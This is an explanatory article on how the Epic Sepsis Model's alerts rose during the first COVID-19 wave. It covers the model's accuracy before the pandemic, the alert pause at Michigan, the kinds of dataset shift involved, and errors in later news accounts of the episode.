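# The Epic Sepsis Model in the COVID-19 surge of 2020: rising alerts, dataset shift and the pause at Michigan

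## Sepsis, the Epic Sepsis Model and the hospital of early 2020

The Epic Sepsis Model (ESM) is a computer score that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals, includes the proprietary score in its software, and hospitals use it to alert nurses and physicians. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that daily alerts rose 43% during the first wave of COVID-19 in spring 2020, while the number of patients fell 35%. The University of Michigan stopped showing the alerts to its staff. The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct, and nobody has since published the model's accuracy for those weeks. Any judgement of the episode therefore depends on what the score computes, what doctors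 mean by sepsis, and how well the model performed before the pandemic.

### What sepsis is

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues and organs. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) gives the definition that most researchers now use, "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". In practice, a patient has sepsis if an infection raises their SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 points each, by two points or more. A platelet count below 150,000 per microlitre adds one point and a mildly raised creatinine level, a sign of impaired kidney function, adds another, so a patient can meet the criterion without looking very ill. About one in ten patients who meet it die in hospital.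 In septic shock, where blood pressure stays low without drugs and the metabolism is badly disturbed, more than four in ten die.

The older definition, from 1991, required an infection plus two of four signs: an abnormal temperature, a heart rate above 90, fast breathing, and an abnormal white-cell count. Doctors call these the SIRS criteria, for systemic inflammatory response syndrome. Singer and colleagues dropped them because many hospital patients meet them without ever having an infection.

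No laboratory test settles whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers who count cases from hospital records have to rely on evidence of what clinicians did. For example, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted an infection as suspected when staff had sent a body fluid for culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics within a set window, and then looked for the two-point rise in SOFA. Such a count leaves out patients whom nobody cultured or treated, however sick they were.

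### Why hours matter, and why hospitals automate the search

Treatment consists largely of antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and delaying it seems to increase the risk of death. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite earlier research in which each hour of delay was associated with a 4% increase in mortality, though an association doesn't establish that delay caused the deaths. If that is a relative increase, as such figures usually are, a patient's 10% risk of death would rise to 10.4% after one hour and to nearly 13% after six. Tarabichi, a lung and critical care physician, pointed out in a 2021 talk to Ohio hospitals, *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, that pressing emergency physicians to act faster raises the risk of misdiagnosis and needless antibiotics, as happened when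 a similar time target was introduced for pneumonia.

Dutta and colleagues put US adult hospitalizations for sepsis at 1.7 million a year. The early signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, look like those of many other conditions, and staff collect them at different times. A nurse may record a temperature at one hour and the laboratory return a blood count at another. Hospitals also have an institutional reason to watch for sepsis, since federal agencies judge them on it. Software that checks every chart all day is an obvious answer. The first systems applied simple rules, with discouraging results. Scott Isbell, director of clinical chemistry at Saint Louis University Hospital, told Aquino (2019) that nearly everybody who came to the hospital set off its alert, which was based on the SIRS criteria, and that "everybody got pop-up fatigue."

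Automated sepsis warnings are widespread, but it is less certain that they save lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies and found about a fifth fewer deaths where an alert was in place. Tarabichi cautions that most such studies compare a hospital before and after it installed an alert, and recorded sepsis mortality tends to fall over time anyway, partly because hospitals diagnose more mild cases. Tarabichi's own hospital system, MetroHealth in Cleveland, ran a randomized trial instead. Between August and December 2019, it showed the Epic alert to emergency staff and pharmacists for 285 patients and hid it for 313. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours when the alert was visible and 3.0 hours when it was hidden, and patients in the visible group spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital. In that group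 4.6% died in hospital, compared with 8.0% in the hidden group, a difference that could be due to chance in a trial of that size. So the alert probably did some good a few months before the pandemic, in an emergency department that had prepared for it.

### How the model turns a chart into an alert

Hospitals were using ESM v1 in 2020. Its successor, ESM v2, which hospitals tune on their own data, came out in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues date v1 to 2018, but *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) describes a Colorado hospital group that licensed an Epic sepsis model in 2017 and was already scoring patients that June. Epic developed v1 on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems, using 80% of them to fit the model and the rest to test it.

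The model uses data ordinarily found in a patient's chart. Aquino lists age and other demographic details, temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, existing diagnoses such as diabetes and heart failure, tubes and intravenous lines, a fairly short set of blood results, and the presence of various drugs. Isbell was surprised that the list did not include lactate, which clinicians commonly measure when they suspect sepsis.

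The model is a penalized logistic regression. Each input has a coefficient, a number that states how much weight the input carries, and the software adds up the weighted inputs:

log-odds of sepsis = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Converting the sum from log-odds to a probability and multiplying by 100 gives the score. "Penalized" means that the fitting procedure discourages large coefficients, which keeps a model with hundreds of candidate inputs from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The coefficients stayed fixed after Epic fitted them, so a fever adds the same amount to the sum in every hospital and every year, whatever is causing fevers at the time.

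In an invented example, a 60-year-old man is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At two o'clock his score is 2, an estimated risk of 2%, and the hospital's alert threshold is 6. A risk of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 0.0204, and a risk of 6% means odds of 6 to 94, or 0.0638. To reach the threshold, his odds must grow by a factor of about 3.1, which adds 1.14 to the log-odds.

At five past two a nurse measures a temperature of 38.6 °C and enters it in the record. Ten minutes later the software rescores the patient with the new value. Epic does not publish the model's coefficients, so this example uses assumed ones. If a fever multiplies the odds of sepsis by 1.5, the patient's risk rises from 2% to 3%. Half an hour later the nurse enters a heart rate of 112, which multiplies the odds by 1.5 again and raises the risk to 4.4%. Then the laboratory returns a raised white-cell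 count, which multiplies the odds by 1.4. Together the three findings multiply the odds by 3.15 and bring the risk to 6.0%. At the next rescoring a warning opens on the nurse's screen, although no single sign was alarming. Had the man started at 4%, say because of diabetes and a urinary catheter, the fever alone would have raised his risk to about 5.9%, almost enough to trigger the warning.

At Saint Louis the pop-up displays a sepsis risk warning and a prepared set of orders. The clinician can open the order set, or can answer that the symptoms do not fit, that the patient needs further assessment, or that treatment is already under way. Antibiotics are among the inputs of v1, so a physician who starts treatment may raise the score further. As a result, a patient whose doctors have already recognized the infection can score higher than one whose doctors have not.

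Sources disagree on how often the score is recalculated. Most say every 15 minutes, but Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, give 20 minutes for Michigan, and in Colorado in 2017 it was about every two hours. Each hospital chooses its own threshold, and Epic suggested a range of 5 to 8. Michigan's operations committee chose 6, MetroHealth used 5, and Saint Louis used 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards.

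A low threshold catches more patients early and interrupts staff more often. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works 'substantially worse' than claimed, researchers find* (2021) describes San Francisco physician Anand Habib's experience with a patient in respiratory failure from interstitial lung disease. The patient was breathless and had a fast heart rate, and the sepsis warning came up two or three times a day. Habib thought the warnings distressed the nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

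### How accurate the model was before the pandemic

A team at the University of Michigan tested v1 on 38,455 hospitalizations at its medical center between December 2018 and October 2019, and published the result in 2021. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalizations. The table sorts all 38,455 by whether the score reached 6 and whether the patient had sepsis.

| | Flagged (score of 6 or higher) | Not flagged | Total |
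|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags, was 33% at Michigan (843 of 2,552). Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag, was 83% (29,775 of 35,903). A nurse looking at a warning cares more about the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have sepsis or go on to develop it. The PPV was 12% (843 of 6,971), so staff had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

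PPV depends heavily on how common sepsis is among the patients the model scores. Bennett and colleagues found a PPV of 44% in Colorado at a threshold of 5, but 18% of hospitalizations there carried a sepsis diagnosis, compared with 7% at Michigan. If sepsis had been as common at Michigan, the model's sensitivity and specificity there would have produced a PPV of about 30%. Different definitions of sepsis are one likely reason for the rest of the gap. Colorado relied on diagnosis codes, while Michigan used clinical criteria that follow those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

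Unlike sensitivity, specificity and PPV, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not change when a hospital moves its alert threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Michigan measured 0.63, where Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Several news reports, including one from MedCity News, wrongly described this as the model being right 63% of the time. At a threshold of 6, the model classified 80% of the Michigan hospitalizations correctly. A program that never raised an alert would have classified 93% correctly because most patients do not have sepsis, so the share of correct answers is a poor measure of a model like this one.

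Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred patients a 6% risk of sepsis, about six of them should turn out to have it. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. For example, doubling every patient's odds would not change the ranking or the AUROC, but it would put many more patients over a fixed threshold. The Michigan team found that v1 was also poorly calibrated.

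Epic's figures differ from Michigan's partly because the two counted success differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing records and had dated the onset of sepsis to the moment when a clinician intervened. A model trained that way learns to predict what clinicians have noticed, at about the time they notice it. Kamran and colleagues later measured the effect in 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations. The AUROC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they kept only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they also dropped scores from after the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture.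 Their data run from October 2018 to December 2020, which includes the first wave of COVID-19, but they pooled the whole period, so the figures cannot show whether the model did better or worse in spring 2020.

In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the Michigan team had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. It also said the threshold was too low for nurses and attending physicians. The complaint about tuning has some merit. MetroHealth, for example, did nine months of silent testing before its trial. The complaint about the threshold is weaker, because 6 is within Epic's suggested range and Michigan chose it for its live alerts.

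### March 2020

Before the pandemic, many of the patients the model scored were in hospital for planned operations, and their fairly normal charts kept the average score down. In March 2020 US hospitals cancelled elective surgery to free beds and staff. In the 24 hospitals that Wong, Cao and colleagues studied, the number of inpatients stayed around 10,000 through the winter, then fell to about 6,600 by the fourth week after the first COVID-19 case. The patients who remained were sicker on average.

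The patients who filled the emptied beds all had the same new disease, COVID-19. More than a quarter of those hospitalized in the first wave went on to intensive care or died. Many patients had a fever, fast breathing and a racing heart. Temperature, breathing rate and heart rate are inputs to ESM v1, and Epic had fitted their coefficients before anyone was hospitalized with COVID-19.

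## How many more alerts there were, and why counts and rates differ

In spring 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan complained that the sepsis model was alerting far too often. Wong, Cao and colleagues later checked whether the data supported the complaint and whether other hospitals had the same experience. Their research letter, published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2021, covers 24 hospitals in four health systems: the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor, NYU Langone Health in New York, Mass General Brigham in Boston and BJC HealthCare in St. Louis.

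### What the researchers counted

The data run from 3 November 2019 to 25 April 2020. Because COVID-19 reached the hospitals at different times, the researchers lined the weeks up by each hospital's first case and called the calendar week of that case day 0. The last week in their table runs to day 41. If all 24 hospitals contributed to that week, as seems likely from the steady census, none had its first case later than the week of 15 March.

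Each patient counted as one alert on any day their score reached 6, however many times it did so. The daily number of alerts is therefore also the number of patients who had one. Dividing that number by the census gives the share of patients with an alert.

The researchers counted at most one alert per patient per day and applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital, although some hospitals warn staff at 5. The totals are therefore not a count of the warnings that appeared on nurses' screens. In the week that began on day 21 there were 1,363 alerts a day, or about 9,500 over the week. A patient who stayed above the threshold all week counted seven times, so the number of different patients with alerts must have been a good deal smaller.

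The table gives the main weeks. Each row is one calendar week, and all the figures are daily ones.

| Week starting on day | Alerts a day | Census | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −56 | 881 | 10,302 | 9% |
| −28 | 983 | 10,245 | 10% |
| −21 | 953 | 10,159 | 9% |
| −14 | 956 | 10,001 | 10% |
| −7 | 894 | 10,189 | 9% |
| 0 (first case) | 921 | 9,830 | 9% |
| 7 | 911 | 8,593 | 11% |
| 14 | 1,042 | 6,861 | 15% |
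| 21 | 1,363 | 6,634 | 21% |
| 28 | 1,478 | 6,475 | 23% |
| 35 | 1,504 | 6,536 | 23% |

The well-known 43% rise in daily alerts compares two of these weeks, the third before the week of the first case and the third after it. Alerts went from 953 to 1,363 a day while the census fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, and the alert rate rose from 9% to 21%. Wong, Cao and colleagues describe this as a change "in the 3 weeks before and after" the first case, which is easy to mistake for a comparison of three-week averages. The average over the three weeks before the week of the first case was 934 alerts a day, and it rose 18% to 1,105 over the three weeks after.

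By the last week of data, alerts were 58% above their level on day −21 and still rising slowly. The 43% figure is correct for the weeks it compares, but the average increase over the first wave was smaller and the peak increase was larger. The choice of starting week matters less. In the eight weeks before the week of the first case, the count stayed between 863 and 983 a day and averaged 921. The rise from that average to day 21 is 48%.

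Over the four weeks from day 14 to day 41, there were about 11,000 more alerts than there would have been if the daily count had stayed at 953.

### Why the rate rose faster than the count

The alert count is the census multiplied by the alert rate. Between the two weeks compared, the census fell to 0.653 of its earlier size and the alert rate grew by a factor of 2.19, so the number of alerts rose by 43% (0.653 × 2.19 = 1.43).

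The alert rate can double even if the number of alerts stays the same. Suppose two patients in a ward of 20 trigger alerts each day, a rate of 10%. If ten patients who never trigger alerts go home, the rate rises to 20%, but the nurses still answer two alerts a day. For this reason, Wong, Cao and colleagues treat the 43% rise in the count, rather than the doubling of the rate, as the sign that the model was creating more work for staff.

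They are right about people who answer alerts for a whole hospital, such as a rapid response team, which goes to deteriorating patients on any ward. For a bedside nurse, it depends on staffing. If a hospital keeps five patients to a nurse as it empties, the number of alerts each nurse gets rises in line with the rate. Five patients together set off about 0.47 alerts a day before the pandemic and 1.03 in the week of day 21, so their nurses went from roughly one alert every other day to one every day. Staffing was far from normal in those weeks, with some nurses off sick and others moved to unfamiliar wards, so the real figure for any one nurse could have been higher or lower. But the change a nurse noticed was probably closer to the doubling of the rate than to the 43% rise in total alerts.

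Across the 24 hospitals, the average number of alerts per hospital rose from 40 to 57 a day, while the average number of patients fell from 423 to 276. But the hospitals differed in size, and one that began with 1,000 patients and changed in the same proportions would have gone from 94 alerts a day to 134.

Individual hospitals did not all follow the pooled figures. Wong, Cao and colleagues plotted each hospital separately and found that the alert rate generally rose in the larger ones but varied much more in the smaller ones. Some of that variation is probably chance. A hospital with 60 patients and a 9% rate has five or six alerts a day, so two or three more patients with pneumonia would raise its rate by about half. Some small hospitals may also have sent their COVID-19 patients to a larger one nearby, which would lower the small hospital's rate and raise the larger one's.

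The separate plots also help to rule out a statistical artefact. Suppose two hospitals have 100 patients each, with alert rates of 5% and 15% and a pooled rate of 10%. If the first hospital sends half its patients home and both hospitals' rates stay the same, the pooled rate rises to 11.7%. Something like this may have added a little to the 21%, but it can't be the main cause, because the rate rose inside the larger hospitals too. It also can't increase the number of alerts.

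### How much of the rise empty beds can explain

According to Wong, Cao and colleagues, two things can explain the higher alert rate: surgeries were cancelled, and the remaining hospitalized patients were sicker on average. Readers can check the first explanation against the paper's table.

The hospitals had 3,525 fewer patients in the week of day 21 than in the week of day −21. If nothing else had changed, the effect of this drop on the alert rate would depend on how often the missing patients would have triggered alerts.

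| Assumption | Alerts a day | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| The missing patients would have alerted as often as the rest | 622 | 9.4% |
| None of the missing patients would have alerted | 953 | 14.4% |
| What happened | 1,363 | 20.5% |

Cancelling surgery could have raised the alert rate to 14.4% at most. The true effect was smaller, because some patients do develop a fever and a fast heart rate after a planned operation. Even at that maximum, having fewer patients explains 5 of the 11 percentage points by which the rate rose. It explains none of the rise in the count, since removing patients does not add alerts. At least 410 alerts a day therefore came from patients who were newly alerting, either because they had just arrived or because they had got worse. If the missing patients would have alerted as often as everyone else, there were 741 new alerts a day.

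The order of events supports this. By the week of day 7, the census had already fallen 15% from its level on day −21, while alerts were within their usual range at 911 a day. The census fell most in the following week, by another 1,700 patients, and alerts rose to 1,042 a day. Between day 14 and day 35, the census fell only 5% while alerts rose 44%, leaving them 65% above their day 7 level.

By day 14, the absence of the missing patients could have raised the rate to 13.9% at most, assuming none of them would have alerted. The actual rate was 15.2%, so cancelled surgery could account for most of the rise up to that week. It could account for very little of the later rise to 23%, which came after the beds had already emptied.

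Higher acuity has to explain the rest, and whether it can depends on what the term means. When the healthiest patients leave, the average remaining patient is sicker, but this is the same effect as the empty beds, with the same limit. Acuity adds alerts only if sicker people come in or the people already there deteriorate. *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, a news item from IHPI, Michigan's health policy institute, gives this broader explanation, that the patients who filled the hospitals in the first wave were in more critical condition than surgical patients and so more likely to trigger alerts.

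In the wider sense, the explanation is very likely correct, but it is not very informative. ESM v1 relies largely on signs of illness, so a very ill patient can score highly with or without sepsis. The number of new alerts does not determine whether they were justified.

The published table does not divide patients by diagnosis, so we can't tell how many of the new alerts came from people with COVID-19. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 of the 6,634 patients in the week of day 21 had the disease. If the other 4,634 alerted at the old rate of 9.4%, they produced 435 alerts a day and the COVID-19 patients produced 928, so 46% of the COVID-19 patients alerted on any given day. If the other patients still produced all 953 of the old daily alerts, the COVID-19 patients produced 410, and 21% of them alerted. Both scenarios fit the published numbers, but a nurse on a COVID-19 ward would have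 had more than twice as many alerts in the first as in the second.

Some of the increase may have come from closer monitoring. A patient is counted if the score reaches 6 even once in a day, and measuring temperature and breathing every hour instead of every four hours gives it more chances to do so. Staff measure very sick patients more often. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this contributed.

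### The pause at Michigan

Nurses at Michigan complained about the alerts long before the count was available. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee and helped to write the 24-hospital study, told IHPI that nurses had reported alerts "at levels that felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it first admitted a patient with COVID-19. That timing corresponds to the week of day 21 in the table or the week after, when the pooled count was 43% to 55% above its level on day −21. Wong, Cao and colleagues found that the pause coincided with the increase in alerting, so the nurses were right that the volume had gone up.

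Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) wrote in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that the decision belonged to the hospital's governing committee for clinical AI. One co-author, evidently Singh, chaired that committee. They wrote that the model had to be deactivated "because of spurious alerting", a claim about accuracy for which they gave no figures. Four months later, in the 24-hospital study, Singh and a different group of co-authors wrote more cautiously that the increase could have resulted from dataset shift, a mismatch between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. They added that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of resources.

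It isn't clear whether the committee looked at a graph of alert volume in April, reviewed some of the flagged patients, or acted on the nurses' reports alone. Singh told IHPI that the reports "ultimately led to" the pause and were the main reason the researchers later looked at the scores.

The pause stopped the warnings, but the software kept scoring patients, which made a later count possible. Kamran and colleagues had scores for Michigan patients up to the end of 2020.

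The alerts came back, but it is hard to say when. In the IHPI item, which followed the study's publication in November 2021, Singh says in the present tense that "we use an alerting threshold of 6" for inpatients. This suggests that the alerts were live again by then, at the old threshold, although Singh may only have been describing how the hospital had set the model up. Firmer evidence comes from a 2026 study by Wong, Currey and colleagues. All four health systems in the study, including Michigan, used v1 for live alerts until they replaced it with v2, and Michigan's v2 data begin on 11 November 2024. So v1 must have returned within four and a half years of the pause, probably within the first 20 months. Michigan does not seem to have published the date of the restart, the reason for it, or any test of the model done beforehand.

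Michigan is the only health system known to have paused the model during the first wave, though others may have done so. Singh told IHPI that many hospitals around the country seemed to have had the same rise in alerts, and the larger hospitals in the study generally show it. A hospital that switches off an alert or raises its threshold has little reason to announce the change, and Michigan's decision became public largely because people involved in it also write research papers. There is no known public record of a pause or recalibration at NYU Langone, Mass General Brigham or BJC HealthCare.

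### How later accounts changed the story

The first news reports got the main numbers right. Fierce Healthcare and Jercich, in *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*, both reported that the researchers had not examined the model's accuracy. Both asked Epic for comment and got none, so the coverage lacks the company's explanation of the rise.

Some news reports made small errors in describing these figures. Fierce Healthcare wrote that "the percentage of sepsis alerts" rose from 9% to 21%, but the figures are percentages of patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model linked to potential alert fatigue after 43% increase* reported that the number of patients admitted fell by 35%, but that was the fall in the census, the number of people in beds on a given day. The census depends on both how many patients arrive and how long they stay. A hospital that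 admits 50 patients a day for four days each has a census of 200, and so does one that admits 25 a day for eight days each. If COVID-19 patients stayed longer than the surgical patients they replaced, admissions fell by more than 35%.

The more serious errors are about accuracy. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes Michigan's earlier test of v1, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and then says the researchers blamed the pandemic for changing the relation between fevers and bacterial sepsis. But the hospitalizations in the test ended in October 2019, so the model was missing two-thirds of cases before any of its patients had COVID-19.

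Halamka and Cerrato make a similar mistake in *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms*. Citing an analysis by the news outlet STAT, they write that the model's predictive value "had dropped significantly" over time because the pandemic changed the patients. Showing a drop requires measurements from both before and after it. The only accuracy figures the article gives for the Epic model are the company's own, and Michigan's lower AUROC also dates from before the pandemic.

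Their article then describes a decline measured in a different sepsis model, whose AUROC fell from 0.73 to below 0.60 by the end of 2015. STAT and researchers at MIT had built that model for an experiment with intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, and a quick reader could easily mistake its results for those of Epic's model.

The 24-hospital study counted alerts, and Singh told IHPI that it "does not quantify alert fatigue". Later publications draw wider conclusions, which are plausible but which the count does not establish. By May 2022 the sepsis model had become a stock example of how COVID-19 "made the algorithms malfunction", as New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022) put it. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious. Its introduction says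 that the additional sepsis alerts "likely were responsible for care disruptions" or for inefficient use of rapid response teams, and that the model may have become less reliable.

A claim about accuracy needs evidence that compares scores with outcomes. The main part of the Kolla paper makes this comparison for a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict hospitalization or death within 90 days, with data on more than five million veterans a year. Among those in the top tenth of risk, the positive predictive value was 15.7% for scores from the end of 2019 and 14.3% for scores from the end of 2020. Nobody has published the outcomes needed to make the same comparison for the Epic model in spring 2020.

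The nearest substitute is a study of nine hospitals by Lyons and colleagues. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse in hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other conditions. Kamran and colleagues cite the same study as showing that the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts between patients with and without COVID-19.

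If that was already true in the first wave, the number of alerts could have risen sharply while the model's ability to rank patients stayed about the same. This inference is tentative because the period covers two and a half years, and treatment changed a great deal between the first wave and the summer of 2022. A model can also keep ranking patients equally well while its calibration is poor.

Quinn's *Dataset Shift in Clinical AI*, a newsletter article for physicians, adds the most to the story. Quinn writes that Michigan's clinicians saw a surge in false positives, withdrew the model, retrained it on newer data and safely put it back into use. Quinn cites the letter by Finlayson and colleagues for all of this, but their account of Michigan ends with the deactivation. They mention retraining only as a general remedy, in a table of ways to deal with different kinds of dataset shift.

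Michigan would also have had trouble retraining v1, because its coefficients were fixed. Wong, Currey and colleagues describe Michigan as using the original model for its alerts until v2 replaced it, so staff almost certainly got the same model back after the pause.

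## Which kind of dataset shift the pandemic was

Dataset shift covers several kinds of change, which have different consequences for the staff who answer the alerts. If the hospitals had more patients who looked ill, and such patients had sepsis as often as before, the extra alerts were about as reliable as the old ones. If a fever had become a weaker sign of sepsis, a larger share of the alerts was wrong. The alert counts are consistent with both explanations, so the evidence has to come from studies of the patients, their treatment and other models.

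### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let X stand for a patient's inputs, such as temperature, age and drugs, and Y for the outcome, which here is whether the patient has sepsis. There are two ways to break down how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(Y) × P(X given Y)

P(X) describes the mix of charts in the hospital, and P(Y) is how common sepsis is. P(Y given X) is the chance that a patient with a particular chart has sepsis, which is what a model like ESM v1 tries to estimate.

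In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y given X) stays the same. Suppose a city hospital buys rural clinics and starts admitting older patients. A 75-year-old with a given chart is as likely to have sepsis as before, but the hospital now has more 75-year-olds.

In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X given Y) stays the same. Influenza, for example, is more common in January than in October, but patients who have it cough and run fevers in much the same way in both months. Gao, Mar and Chen (2021) call this "prior probability shift" in *More Generalizable Models For Sepsis Detection Under Covariate Shift*.

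In concept shift, P(Y given X) changes, so the same chart data indicate a different risk. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, give the example of troponin, a protein that doctors measure when they suspect a heart attack. Older tests were rarely positive without a heart attack. Newer tests are more sensitive and are positive in other conditions too, so a model trained on the old tests would overestimate the chance of a heart attack when a new test is positive.

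The definitions overlap more than they seem to. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a disease given a chart are

odds of Y given X = odds of Y × P(X given Y) / P(X given not Y)

When influenza becomes more common, the first term on the right rises, and a patient with a cough and a fever is more likely to have influenza than a patient with the same symptoms was in October. So P(Y given X) changes under label shift too, but the odds change by the same factor for every chart, so adding one constant to the model's log-odds corrects it. With troponin, the last term changes, and no single constant corrects this. Parmigiani (2023), in *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules*, counts any change in P(Y given X) as concept shift. For the sepsis model, it is more useful to keep the term for changes in how strongly a sign indicates sepsis, apart from any change in how common sepsis is.

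### The explanation from Michigan

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, the July 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues, gives two explanations for the Michigan pause. The first is that "changes in patients' demographic characteristics" caused the spurious alerts. Taken literally, this is covariate shift, meaning that the patients differed in age or background from earlier ones. The second is that dataset shift "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis", which is concept shift. Both could be true, but they need different evidence, and the letter has no data for either. It does not give the share of feverish patients who had sepsis before or during the pandemic, and it cites no source for the Michigan case. The supplement expands the letter's table of examples but adds nothing about Michigan.

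The claim still deserves some weight, because the co-author who chaired the hospital's AI committee may well have heard about individual patients from the nurses and physicians who treated them. But that co-author was also explaining their own committee's decision, and the committee's impression from a few weeks of crisis is weak evidence about a statistical relationship.

Wong and colleagues wrote, more cautiously, that dataset shift could have caused the increase, but they cited the letter for this, so their 24-hospital study is not independent support for the explanation. They define dataset shift as worse performance resulting from a change in case mix, and the letter's definition also requires that the model underperform. Under these definitions, a count of alerts cannot show that dataset shift happened, because the extra alerts might have been correct. It is clearer to treat shift as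 a change in the data and to ask separately whether that change worsened the model's performance.

Parmigiani, a biostatistician, cites both publications and is more definite than either. Parmigiani writes that Wong and colleagues "quantified the performance" of sepsis models at 24 hospitals, and that the model got worse because fever means something different in COVID-19 patients, citing the more frequent alerts as evidence. But the 24-hospital study did not measure performance, and it does not mention fever. Alerts may have become more frequent because the model got worse or because more patients had sepsis.

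### How the patients' charts changed

The best evidence on the inputs comes from *Empiric Antibacterial Therapy and Community-Onset Bacterial Co-Infection* (Vaughn, Gandhi and colleagues, 2020). Trained staff reviewed the records of 1,705 adults, a roughly random sample of those with confirmed COVID-19 discharged from 38 Michigan hospitals between 13 March and 18 June 2020. The table lists the study's findings beside inputs of ESM v1. Epic does not publish the coefficients, so the last column is a judgement about direction only.

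| Input | COVID-19 patients in the first two days in hospital | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, white cells | 74% had at least two abnormal | Up |
| White-cell count alone | Median 6,800 per microlitre, which is normal | Little or none |
| Age | Median 65 | Slightly up |
| Existing diagnoses | 26% had moderate or severe kidney disease | Up for some |
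| Breathing tube | 7% were on a ventilator | Up for a few |
| Antibiotics | 57% received them | Up |

The 74% in the first row met the older criteria for suspecting sepsis, which date from 1991. White-cell counts were mostly normal, so temperature, heart rate and breathing rate must account for most of the abnormal findings. A smaller group, 28%, also had a failing organ by the study's criteria, which included low blood pressure, high lactate and the need for a ventilator.

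Vaughn and colleagues did not compare these patients with those who would normally have been in the same beds, but someone recovering from a planned hip replacement is much less likely to have both a fever and fast breathing. P(X) therefore changed in two ways that spring. Patients with near-normal charts stayed away, which by itself could have raised the alert rate to at most about 14%, and patients with abnormal vital signs arrived.

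Demographics in the narrow sense can explain little of this. The COVID-19 patients were about nine years older than the patients in Michigan's pre-pandemic test of v1, whose median age was 56 according to *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. If each extra decade of age multiplied the odds of sepsis by 1.1, nine years would raise a 4% risk to 4.3%, well short of the threshold of 6. In the letter, "demographic characteristics" probably refers loosely to the whole mix of patients.

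If covariate shift were the only change and the model were well calibrated, staff would get more alerts, but the same share would be correct. In a hypothetical hospital, 100 patients have a 3% risk of sepsis and 100 have an 8% risk. With a threshold of 6, the second group produces 100 alerts, of which 8 are correct. If the groups change to 50 and 150 patients, there are 150 alerts, of which 12 are correct. Alerts rise by half, while the PPV stays at 8%.

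ESM v1 was already poorly calibrated, and covariate shift can do more damage to a model that only approximates the true relation. Gao and colleagues tested this on 1,431 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 1,600 without, using six vital signs. They split the patients into two groups by blood pressure, trained models on one group and tested them on the other. Because blood pressure was itself an input, the split changed P(X) without changing the relation between inputs and sepsis. The AUROC of a logistic regression, the type of model that Epic used, fell from 0.79 when it trained on patients from both groups to 0.67 when it trained on only one and was tested on the other. The AUROC of random forests, which can fit curved relations, fell much less, from 0.82 to 0.77.

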